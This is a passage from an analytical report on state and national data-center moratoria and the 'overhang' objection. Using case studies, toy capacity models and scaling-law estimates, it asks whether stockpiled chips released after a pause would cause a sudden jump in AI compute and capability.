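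By then Abbott had lost the governor's election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027. She wants a moratorium until the legislature passes "real protections" (Foxhall 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Texas could therefore halt permits, resume them and halt them again within about four months.

Hinojosa can probably extend the pause on her own, but Republicans still control the state Senate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). The legislature's session ends in May 2027, and Texas legislators normally meet only every other year. If they failed to agree by then on the protections she promised, she would have to either lift the moratorium without those protections or keep it much longer than planned.

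Her moratorium's effect on chips depends on which projects it stops. She said in an interview that it would apply only to new permits, which reassured one investor, according to Zeitlin. An analyst at Modo Energy told Zeitlin that in that case developers should worry more about getting enough chips. If she stopped projects already under construction, some of the chips ordered for them could end up in storage.

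### Maine, East Fishkill and the overall picture

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium bill, LD 307, in April 2026, before New York's ban. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), so it blocked no data centers.

Many local moratoria are also in force. In June 2026, the town board of East Fishkill, New York, adopted a three-year moratorium after residents protested against a proposed one-gigawatt data center. If the whole country adopted such a ban, several gigawatts of chips could pile up in that time, but a developer blocked by one town can look for another.

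| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it blocks | What can continue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Proposed | Construction and upgrades, including work under way | Existing data centers, without upgrades | Congress passes a set of protections and expressly ends it |
| New York executive order | In force | State environmental permits at 50 MW and above | Projects with complete applications, or that need only local permits | The state finishes a study, with no deadline |
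| New York legislature's bill | Awaiting the governor's decision at last report | State permits at 20 MW and above | Smaller data centers | After one year |
| Texas grid freeze | Audit due December 10 | New grid connections for large data centers | Many smaller projects and those with their own power | The state finishes an audit |
| Texas permit freeze | Over since November 16 | State environmental permits | Projects that already had permits | Ended when ERCOT had collected its information |
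| Maine's LD 307 | Vetoed | Nothing | Everything | Never began |
| East Fishkill | In force | New data centers in the town | Projects elsewhere | After three years |

### Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were taking up scarce land and using about 7 percent of the country's electricity. In roughly the previous five years, the government had approved about 770 megawatts of data centers on state industrial land, or around 150 megawatts a year. Companies continued to open sites that already had approval.

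In 2022, Singapore began to accept new projects again, but only through a competition for a small amount of capacity, judged partly on how efficiently the proposed data centers would use electricity. In July 2023, the government chose four proposals with a combined capacity of about 80 megawatts. In 2024, when the country had more than 1.4 gigawatts in operation, the government said it would make room for at least another 300 megawatts. It invited bids for at least 200 megawatts in December 2025. More than three years after it started to reopen, Singapore had awarded only about half as much capacity through the competition as it used to approve in a single year.

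The surge happened across the border, in the Malaysian state of Johor. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data centers there in 2021 and more than 1,000 by 2024, though the later figure includes projects that were under construction or only planned. Johor also had cheap land and willing officials, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. But it began while Singapore was closed to new data centers, and it helps explain why Singapore saw no rush when it reopened, since many of the companies it had turned away had already gone elsewhere.

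Ireland restricted grid connections instead of permits. In November 2021, its energy regulator told the grid operators to favor data centers that could generate their own power or were in areas where the grid had spare capacity. Dublin had very little, and the national operator, EirGrid, indicated it didn't expect to connect new data centers there before 2028. Companies that already had connection agreements could continue to expand.

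Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes data centers' electricity use, which is a rough guide to their capacity. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 14 percent in 2021 and 22 percent in 2024. Their consumption grew by 31 percent in 2022, 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Other factors may have contributed to the slowdown, but growth should fade gradually like this when a government blocks new agreements and honors the old ones. Companies can anticipate the slowdown and order less equipment, so a stockpile is less likely than if all construction stopped on one day.

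In December 2025, Ireland's regulator replaced its temporary approach with a permanent policy. New data centers must provide generation or storage on or near their sites to match their demand, and most of their electricity must eventually come from new renewable projects in Ireland. Few data centers could have opened under these rules by the end of 2026, so it is too early to know how much construction the policy will allow. But a developer that has to supply its own power plant can't immediately start using a large stockpile of chips.

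These cases are better evidence about the politics of moratoria than about whether moratoria create stockpiles of computing hardware. Singapore and Ireland are small, and companies could install their computers in other countries. Changing the law also couldn't fix shortages of land or grid capacity. Singapore still had little land when it reopened, and Dublin's grid was still crowded. A country that banned data centers out of fear of advanced AI might have plenty of land and electricity when it lifted the ban.

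### Do temporary bans end suddenly?

Heninger expected a temporary ban on AI development to be extended or replaced by permanent rules, mainly for political reasons. When the ban is due to expire, it will be the status quo, and the people who got it passed will still be around. The industry that opposed it will probably have lost money and influence. Legislators also have more to gain from acting on a new problem than from repealing an old rule, and even a party that wins an election after promising repeal can fail to carry it out.

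In one of his examples, the National Academy of Sciences called a halt in 1974 to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because some of the experiments might be dangerous. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year and replaced the halt with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and restricted others. Regulators have since relaxed some of the guidelines, but the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

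Singapore and Ireland followed the same pattern, and New York plans to. Public opinion in New York also fits Heninger's account. In a September 2026 Siena University poll, 63 percent of voters said they wouldn't want a data center near their part of the state after the moratorium expired. Tech:NYC supports Hochul's approach, which suggests that the industry isn't very worried about permanent rules.

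Texas fits Heninger's argument less well. An agency ended the permit freeze there in one day, before the auditors had reported or the legislature had passed any new rules. A freeze that a governor or regulator imposes by letter can easily end this way, because lifting it doesn't require a vote. But voters had just elected a governor who promised a tougher moratorium, so the end may be temporary.

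Elections can also end moratoria. Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed the pause and accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses". Only 2 percent of likely voters told Quinnipiac University that AI data centers were the most important issue in the race. If so few people vote on the issue, a governor might be able to lift a moratorium without losing many votes, even if most voters support it. A court could also end New York's pause, because it isn't clear how far a governor can suspend permits by executive order. But a sudden end to the pause would mostly let permit applications proceed, and the applicants would still have to build their data centers.

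Heninger's claim that a ban weakens the industry may not hold for data centers. A national moratorium would make computing scarcer, so companies that already had data centers could charge more for it. The delay might make the largest AI companies richer, and some might prefer to keep out new competitors. But investors took the Texas election as bad news. Zeitlin reports that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by almost 19 percent afterwards.

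A security scare is the most plausible way for a moratorium to end suddenly. If American officials came to believe that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, they might lift a national moratorium at once. They might also suspend environmental reviews, override local objections and give AI data centers priority for electricity. None of the completed cases tests this possibility, because Singapore, Ireland and the biologists of 1975 weren't trying to win an arms race.

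However, companies are less likely to be ready when a moratorium ends unexpectedly. Buyers who expect it to last for years will probably cancel their orders, leaving few chips to release if a scare ends it early. A fixed term gives companies the best reason to prepare, while an open-ended ban is easier to end without warning. The overhang objection is strongest when a moratorium ends all at once and nearly everyone expects it to, as with a national ban that has a firm expiry date and no rules to replace it.

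### How to let the chips out slowly

A government worried about a sudden release could limit how much new capacity companies switch on each year after a moratorium. In the hypothetical two-year delay, factories make 6 gigawatts of chips a year and 8 gigawatts are in storage when the delay ends. The table compares a sudden release with a limit of 8 gigawatts a year.

| End of year | Running with no delay (GW) | Running with a sudden release (GW) | Running with the limit (GW) | Stored with the limit (GW) |
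|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| 4 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 6 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 0 |

The biggest yearly increase falls from 14 gigawatts to 8, but catching up takes four years instead of one. If the limit were 6 gigawatts a year, the yearly increase would be no bigger than without the delay, and capacity would permanently stay 8 gigawatts behind.

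The yearly limit would be expensive. At Nvidia's revenue of $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, 8 gigawatts of chips cost $200 billion to $320 billion, and many of them would be obsolete before the limit allowed their use. The loss would be smaller if the government announced the limit at the start, because companies would have less reason to buy chips for a rush that the law wouldn't allow. The government would also have to decide who could build, perhaps through a competition like Singapore's or an auction. Either method could favor the biggest companies, and both would give developers who lost a reason to go abroad. The same scare that ended the moratorium could also end the yearly limit.

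Another approach is to limit chip purchases during the moratorium to what new sites can hold. If new sites can take only 2 gigawatts of chips a year, companies could buy only that much and would have no surplus to store. After the moratorium, capacity could grow only as fast as chip factories restored production, which might take a year or more.

Limiting chip purchases would hurt chipmakers far more than a moratorium alone. Cutting purchases by 4 gigawatts a year would cost Nvidia roughly $100 billion to $160 billion in annual sales, and it has already committed to buying parts for many of those chips. The limit would also need other countries' help. The United States can restrict what American companies buy, but most of the factories that make advanced AI chips are in Taiwan and could sell to customers elsewhere. The lost production might be an advantage for people who want to slow AI down.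 It would turn a delay in building data centers into a broader limit on compute, which would provoke political opposition.

A milder rule could bar chipmakers from delivering AI chips until the buyer had a powered place to run them. Chipmakers would then have to hold any surplus themselves, so they would cut production sooner. The rule wouldn't eliminate the stockpile, since Nvidia could keep making chips and store them. Inspectors would have to check that buyers had the space they claimed, and customers could wait longer for chips after their sites opened.

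Governments can also reduce the release through the terms of the moratorium. They can let companies finish buildings already under construction but refuse permits for new ones, so that few empty halls remain when the moratorium ends. They can also allow upgrades in existing data centers, which would put some of the new chips to work immediately. Both exemptions would make the moratorium less effective while it lasted. With 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas alone, an exemption for unfinished buildings could postpone most of a national moratorium's effect for years.

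## How much computing power could come online at once?

In the hypothetical two-year delay, every stored chip was running within a year of the delay's end. That would have required builders who had been opening 2 gigawatts of sites a year to open 14 gigawatts in the third year. Whether they could depends on how far along the sites were. A finished hall that lacks only permission to draw power might start within weeks, but an unbuilt one needs walls, transformers, cooling and a source of electricity, most of which have long waiting lists.

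### Eighteen months and a transformer

Building a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks energy projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, although Epoch AI uses the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached each milestone. Both figures leave out most of the preparation. More than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis published by SemiAnalysis.

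Knuhtsen and colleagues follow one unusually fast project in New Jersey. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast materials and a lot of prefabrication. The shell went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer to install than the shell had taken to build. In mid-December, workers were still installing the chillers for the second 25 megawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the whole 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry. Delays are common even on ordinary schedules. More than half of data center projects in 2025 ran at least three months late, according to Construction Executive's *Power, People, Parts* (2026).

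Some data center equipment takes longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. A large data center needs transformers to reduce the high voltage of long-distance power lines to a level it can use. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey from the second quarter of 2025 in which buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects power plants to the grid. pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for the largest units. Some brokers told POWER that there is no real shortage and that buyers' purchasing practices are the bottleneck.

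Suppose a moratorium stops developers from building for a year, and construction then takes 18 months. A developer who ordered a transformer on the first day of the moratorium would receive it after 128 weeks, two weeks before the building was ready. A developer who waited until the moratorium ended to order one would have a finished building without a transformer for almost a year.

Developers can therefore save a lot of time by ordering during a moratorium, if they can pay to keep their place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems commonly prepay 10 to 15 percent. If one buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives the slot to the next buyer, which might be a utility or a factory owner. A developer that gave up its orders during a moratorium would join the back of the queue afterwards.

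Manufacturers are unlikely to expand for a brief rush. A new factory can take two or three years to build, and Hitachi Energy's transformer plant in South Boston, announced in September 2025, won't open until 2028. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that such factories earn back their cost over decades, so at normal profit margins they are worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years.

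### Power, people and hot racks

Gas turbines are also scarce. In July 2026, the turbine maker GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 delivery (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Connecting to the grid can take even longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. A contractor quoted by Utility Dive says a site with good land and fiber access still stalls if the utility can't commit to a date for delivering power.

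A shortage of workers could also limit how much computing power comes online at once. A data center of 250,000 square feet can need about 1,500 skilled tradespeople, according to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*. Benoit Bazin, who runs the building materials company Saint-Gobain, named labor as one of the industry's main bottlenecks in an interview covered in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Tom's Hardware). In a survey cited by EnergyNow (2026), 59 percent of utility employers had difficulty hiring line workers in 2024. Electricians who lost their data center jobs during a moratorium would have little trouble finding other work, and developers might have to pay a lot to get them back.

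Cooling limits which chips can go into a finished hall. A rack of liquid-cooled GB300s needs up to 142 kilowatts, while racks of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips will eventually need about 300, according to the Los Angeles Times. The industry is preparing for racks that need nearly a megawatt.

A hall designed for new racks can leave much of its power unused if it is filled with stored ones that draw less. Suppose a 100-megawatt hall delivers 70 megawatts to the AI hardware, enough for about 233 new racks at 300 kilowatts each. If it had only that many rack positions and the owner filled them with stored GB300s, the racks would draw only 33 megawatts, less than half of the power intended for AI. Designers could leave space for extra racks, but they would have to decide before knowing which chips the owner would install.

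Changing the design during construction causes delays. Specifications often change as new GPUs come out, according to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine. Knuhtsen and colleagues give an example from Denton, Texas, where the developer Core Scientific cited a redesign connected with Nvidia's GB200 as one reason it fell behind.

### Sightline's missing gigawatts

In early 2026, Sightline Climate was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts, with a total capacity of 190 gigawatts, that developers had announced worldwide since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts of that capacity was under construction. The other 11 gigawatts had only been announced. Sightline predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 wouldn't open that year. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity was late, and developers postponed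 the opening dates of another 10 percent of projects.

The outlook for 2027 was similar. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) reports that developers had scheduled more than 25 gigawatts for that year, with less than 10 under construction.

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reject these figures. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in their own buildings, and that Sightline had mostly counted big public announcements, many of which were never going to open in 2026. Their own year-end forecast for the large cloud companies' North American sites changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, so it has a reason to disparage Sightline's. But its criticism is convincing about the canceled half, because a project with no financing or equipment on order hasn't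 been delayed when it fails to open.

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, July 2026) reports the same totals from Sightline, now called Currence, so it doesn't independently confirm them. According to CTVC's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, Currence has also said that about half of announced American capacity will never be built.

The dispute over the 11 gigawatts matters little to the overhang objection, because nobody had started building that capacity and it couldn't have taken stored chips for at least another year. Stored chips could come online quickly only in finished halls, and few of those are empty. At the end of 2025, vacancy in the main American data center markets was a record low of 1.4 percent, according to 10/12 Industry Report. At that rate, 20 gigawatts of data centers would have room for about 0.3 gigawatts of stored chips. For much more than that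 to come online at once, a large stock of empty halls would have to build up during the delay itself.

### One year, three outcomes

The amount of computing power that could come online at once depends heavily on the stage at which a government stops projects. In a simple illustrative model, AI data centers draw 20 gigawatts at the start. Each year, factories make enough chips to use another 10 gigawatts, and builders open sites with 10 gigawatts of capacity. The government then blocks projects for one year.

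These numbers are round but plausible. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Its estimate for all AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 is about 30 gigawatts.

In Case A, the government blocks only energization. Builders keep finishing sites and factories keep making chips, so after a year there are 10 gigawatts of finished sites and enough chips to fill them. When the block ends, these sites can start almost simultaneously. Operating capacity rises from 20 gigawatts to 30, a 50% increase, and the usual 10 gigawatts of new sites open over the following year.

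In Case B, the government blocks construction starts. Builders can finish what they have begun, and construction takes 18 months, so sites keep opening at the normal rate throughout the block and for six months afterwards. Then nothing opens for a year. During that gap, 10 gigawatts of chips go into storage, and there are no empty sites for them. When sites start opening again, builders complete 12 gigawatts a year. New chips fill 10 of those, leaving 2 gigawatts a year for the backlog, which takes five years to clear.

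Case C is the same as Case B, except that buyers halve their chip orders during the gap, so only 5 gigawatts of chips go into storage.

| End of year | Running with no block (GW) | Case A: running (GW) | Case B: running (GW) | Case B: stored (GW) | Case C: running (GW) | Case C: stored (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 2.5 |
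| 3 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 9 | 41 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 53 | 7 | 53 | 2 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 5 | 65 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 77 | 3 | 75 | 0 |
| 7 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 1 | 85 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

The year 1 figure for Case A is from just before the block ends. In Case B, the backlog clears halfway through year 8.

Case A is the rush that the overhang objection predicts. In Case B, capacity never grows by more than 12 gigawatts a year, compared with 10 without the block. When sites begin to open again, capacity grows from 35 gigawatts to 47 in a year, or by 34 percent. Without the block, it would have grown by 29 percent in the year after it reached 35 gigawatts.

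In Case B, the block doesn't affect computing power while it is in force. The shortage begins six months after the block ends, which would give chip buyers 18 months' warning. Nvidia orders most of its parts about a year ahead, so its customers would have time to cut their orders before Nvidia committed to making the chips.

Companies would have good reason to buy fewer chips. Cases B and C have the same operating capacity for the first five years, because buildings are the limit until then. A company that buys the other 5 gigawatts of chips during the gap can't use them until year 6, when they would have lost much of their value. Buying fewer chips does have a later drawback, because Case C stays 5 gigawatts behind unless chip factories eventually make more than 10 gigawatts a year.

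### Longer delays and faster builders

In Case B, chips pile up for as long as the block lasts, then come online as fast as builders open sites. If the block lasts D years and builders then open b gigawatts of sites a year, the backlog is 10 × D gigawatts and takes 10 × D ÷ (b − 10) years to clear. The table gives the time to clear the backlog for different block lengths and building rates.

| Length of block | Chips stored (GW) | 10 GW a year | 12 GW a year | 15 GW a year | 20 GW a year |
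|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | never | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 10 | never | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 years | 20 | never | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 years | 30 | never | 15 | 6 | 3 |

A longer block would make the catch-up last longer but not go faster, because builders' output limits how much capacity can open each year. If builders can open 12 gigawatts a year, they would still open only that much each year after a three-year block. Most of the stored chips would be worthless long before there were data centers to put them in.

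An estimate of 12 gigawatts a year may be too low, because the industry has expanded quickly before. If half to 70 percent of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 open on time, as Sightline's prediction implies, that year's total will be 8 to 11 gigawatts, up from the nearly 6 that Axios reported for 2025. That would be an increase of at least a third in one year, so building 15 gigawatts a year once a block ends doesn't look impossible. But builders achieved that growth during a boom, with suppliers and workers already in place, and after a year without new projects they would probably start from a worse position. They would also have to grow faster than chip factories, since the backlog shrinks only when new sites can hold more chips than the factories are making.

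Growth in chip output makes the jump in Case A larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, partly because new chips were better. If a government had blocked energization everywhere for a year like that, the stored chips would have had twice the computing power of those already running. Switching them on would have tripled the total, compared with an increase of half in the model.

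### Getting ready during the delay

Developers can prepare to build during a block on construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe several ways they already prepare. Big companies hold land in many places, so they can build elsewhere if one community turns them down. Other firms sell or lease "powered land", which has a grid connection or will have one soon. Customers order transformers and other equipment with long delivery times well before construction begins. Some buy factory slots before choosing a site, according to pv magazine. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with the electricity they will generate.

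If developers did all this during a one-year block, they could begin every postponed project on the day the block ended. Case B would then look much more like Case A. Eighteen months later, 10 gigawatts of sites would open at about the same time, with 10 gigawatts of chips ready to install, and operating capacity would jump 29 percent, from 35 gigawatts to 45.

The building industry might find this easier than it sounds. In normal times, the model has 15 gigawatts under construction. By the end of the block, only 5 gigawatts are left, so starting 10 gigawatts of postponed projects brings the total back to 15. If builders also start new projects at the usual rate, the total stays there for six months and then climbs to 25 gigawatts, two-thirds more than normal. The harder problem is that the postponed projects would all need concrete in the same months and electricians in the same later months.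 Some would surely fall behind, which might spread the jump over a year.

On-site power plants would help developers who can't get a grid connection in time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene was designed to start on gas power generated at the site and connect to the grid later. Only 3 percent of the data centers due in 2026 would rely solely on their own power, according to Latitude Media (2026). But *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) found that sites generating some or all of their own electricity made up less than 10 percent of announced projects and nearly half of announced capacity. A few large campuses with turbines already delivered could therefore run a lot of stored chips.

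Data centers that generate their own power can also face serious delays. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was to run on gas turbines, and in part of the permit application, the choice of turbines depended on which were available to buy. In April 2026, after trouble with air pollution permits, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which still needed gas from a pipeline that regulators blocked. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the site to get its first power in 2029. The pipeline might still be built during a moratorium on data centers, but the moratorium wouldn't remove the other obstacles.

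Prefabricated halls would let stored chips come online sooner, but they would also leave less time for chips to pile up. Suppose developers could finish a large site in 10 months, the time DataOne took for a much smaller one, instead of 18. After a one-year block on construction starts, the first new sites would open four months after the last old ones, so only 3.3 gigawatts of chips would have gone into storage. Even if all 10 gigawatts of postponed sites opened on the same day, operating capacity would rise by less than 10 percent, because most of the new halls would still lack chips.

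That protection disappears after a longer block. If construction starts were blocked for two years and new sites then took 10 months to build, the gap would last 16 months. More than 13 gigawatts of chips would go into storage, and developers would have had two years to prepare 20 gigawatts of sites. If they could start building on all of these sites at once, capacity would jump from 35 gigawatts to about 48, a 38 percent increase. To do that, they would need to have kept their land, equipment orders and grid connections for two years without any income from them. They would also need to bring back builders who had been out of data center work for months, and they would need chip buyers not to have followed the example of Case C.

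### The strongest case

Among moratoria that end suddenly and on schedule, the overhang objection is strongest against a national block on energizing data centers that lasts about a year. Developers would keep building and chip buyers would keep buying because the halls would soon be useful. The halls would also suit the stored racks, since both would date from the same period. In the model, computing power rises by half almost at once when the block ends.

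Testing, repairs and the power grid would still limit how quickly the sites could start up. If 30 percent of the power goes to cooling and other losses, 10 gigawatts of sites would hold about 49,000 GB300 racks. Workers could install many of them during the block, but would still have to test them and fix whatever failed. Texas's record demand is about 85 gigawatts, so switching on 10 gigawatts there would add almost 12 percent, and grid operators would want to spread the increase over weeks or months. The load would be easier to absorb if the sites were scattered across the country.

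A longer block on energization could produce a bigger jump, but only if developers kept starting halls they couldn't use. If they started no new halls once the block began, they would still finish the 15 gigawatts already under construction. Filling those halls would raise capacity from 20 gigawatts to at most 35, however long the block lasted.

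## Would a sudden increase in computing power cause a jump in AI capability?

The overhang objection is strongest if a national block on powering up data centers ends after a year and computing power then rises by half almost at once. If developers used the whole increase for larger training runs with their existing methods, the new models would probably gain about two months' worth of ordinary progress. The gain could be several times larger if AI systems were doing much of the research by then.

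### Three uses for a chip

AI developers use compute for the large training runs that produce the models they release, for experiments that help researchers decide how to do the next run, and for running finished models for users. Running a model is called inference, and it happens each time somebody asks a chatbot a question.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. The estimate is based on documents OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, so it is only approximate.

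| Use | OpenAI's spending in 2024 | How soon extra compute would help |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion | After months, when a new model is ready |
| Experiments and other research | About $4.5 billion | Gradually, as researchers find better methods |
| Running models for users | About $1.8 billion | Almost immediately |

Two Chinese developers also spent only a small share of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, to generating synthetic training data and to models that the companies never released.

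A delay affects the three uses at different speeds. Users notice a compute shortage first, through slower service, stricter limits or higher prices. When new machines arrive, those problems ease within days, and existing models can also run longer on each answer. Training a better model takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. Even if a company could switch on all its stored chips at once, the first model trained on them would be months away.

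### Taking chips from users

If new data centers are delayed, a developer can give training a larger share of the compute it already has. At OpenAI's 2024 spending, moving a quarter of the compute that served users to final training runs would have nearly doubled the compute for those runs. Putting half of all its compute into final runs would have increased it almost sevenfold, without any new data centers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months.

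A company would have to take the chips for a bigger training run from other uses. Serving fewer customers could reduce revenue, and losing a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion would have cost it more than $900 million. Taking compute from experiments instead would have made it harder for researchers to learn how to use a bigger run. Chips that serve customers from many different places may also be hard to combine for a single run. But in a general shortage a company can raise its prices, and one that fears losing its lead might accept a year of unhappy customers.

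Developers can also outbid other users of compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned around a third of the total, but their AI labs may have used only about half of that. The rest would have gone to cloud customers, recommendation systems and other work.

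Suppose the five leading AI companies have 9 of the world's 20 gigawatts of compute when a delay stops all growth. If they outbid everyone else until they have 16, their compute grows by 78 percent while the world's stays the same. Such growth can't last long. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If all five companies grew that fast, they would take over everyone else's compute within about eight months.

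A short facility delay may therefore barely slow the most advanced models. Ordinary users, smaller developers and businesses that rent chips for other purposes would lose out instead. When the delay ends, much of the new capacity would go to these groups, and the leading developers would have little lost progress to make up.

A developer that shifts compute to its largest training run during the delay also has less left to shift afterwards. Suppose its total compute rises by half when the delay ends. If its largest run already uses half of the old total, the next one can be at most three times as large, even if it uses every chip. If the largest run uses only 7 percent, the next could be about 20 times as large, but most of that increase would come from moving chips between uses, which the developer could have done at any time.

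More compute doesn't always lead to a larger final training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI expected its total annual spending on research compute to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

### What half as much compute again would buy

Researchers can predict fairly well how much a language model improves when they train it with more compute. They measure its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. In the simplest version of the relation,

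loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, and a and b are numbers that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent b is small, so the loss falls slowly.

For example, suppose b is 0.05. Increasing compute by 50 percent multiplies the loss by 1.5^(−0.05), or about 0.98, so the loss falls by about 2 percent. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by about another 11 percent.

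*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports larger exponents, of 0.09 to 0.15, but they apply only to the avoidable part of the loss. The rest is unavoidable, since no model can predict text perfectly. If the loss is 2.9 and 1.9 of it is unavoidable, an exponent of 0.093 means that 50 percent more compute lowers the other 1.0 by about 4 percent. The total loss falls from 2.90 to 2.86, a little over 1 percent.

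A small fall in loss can still produce a large gain in capability. Most words in a text are easy to guess, but the hard ones might include the step in a proof where a mistake ruins everything after it. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 99 percent of the time, it finishes the task without an error 37 percent of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99.5 percent, it finishes without an error 61 percent of the time. On another task, the same fall in loss might make no visible difference.

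On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that intelligence probably has thresholds. Their example is the change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence, which was gradual for the creatures going through it but very fast by the standards of evolution. If they're right, a modest gain could matter far more at one level of ability than at another. But a smooth increase in compute could cross the same threshold, so thresholds alone aren't a reason to expect more trouble from a delay.

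A more direct measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). At that rate, 50% more training compute would add about 2.6 points (6.5 × ln(1.5)). For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

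We can also compare the jump with normal progress. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods triple the effectiveness of each unit every year, "effective compute" grows 13.5-fold a year. The table uses that rate to show how long normal progress would take to match each increase in compute.

| Increase in training compute | Fall in loss if b = 0.05 | Gain on the index (points) | Equivalent normal progress |
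|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2% | 2.6 | 2 months |
| 3 times | 5% | 7.1 | 5 months |
| 10 times | 11% | 15.0 | 11 months |

These estimates could be too high because larger models also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better methods. They could be too low for a developer that gets a disproportionate share of the new chips. If its capacity grows from 3 to 8 gigawatts while the world's grows from 20 to 30, it has 2.7 times as much compute as before, equivalent to about four and a half months of normal progress.

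Two to five months of progress arriving in one new model would be noticeable. But AI companies already release models that are several months of progress ahead of their predecessors, because each model takes several months to make.

### Would a shortage lead to better methods?

The argument so far assumes that methods stay the same. A supporter of the overhang objection might say that this leaves out the most important effect of a delay, which is that developers who can't get more chips look for more efficient methods. Those methods would then multiply the effect of the stored chips when they come into use.

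Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted the first step. He thought that people who are good at building bigger training runs aren't necessarily good at inventing better methods, and that the inventors aren't limited by money. It's also hard to explain why a company that could easily improve its methods faster wasn't already doing so.

Cunningham and colleagues' explanation is that companies have had no reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, because they expected their runs to keep getting bigger. A long shortage would give them a reason. University researchers, who seldom have much compute, already work on getting better results from limited compute.

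Even if a shortage does lead to better methods, in the usual model they don't change the proportional jump when the delay ends. That model defines effective compute as the efficiency of the methods multiplied by the amount of hardware. Suppose efficiency rises ninefold during a two-year delay. Developers can use the better methods on their existing machines straight away, so effective compute has already risen ninefold by the time the delay ends. Adding 50% more hardware then raises it from 9 to 13.5 times its original level, the same 50% increase that the hardware would have produced without the better methods.

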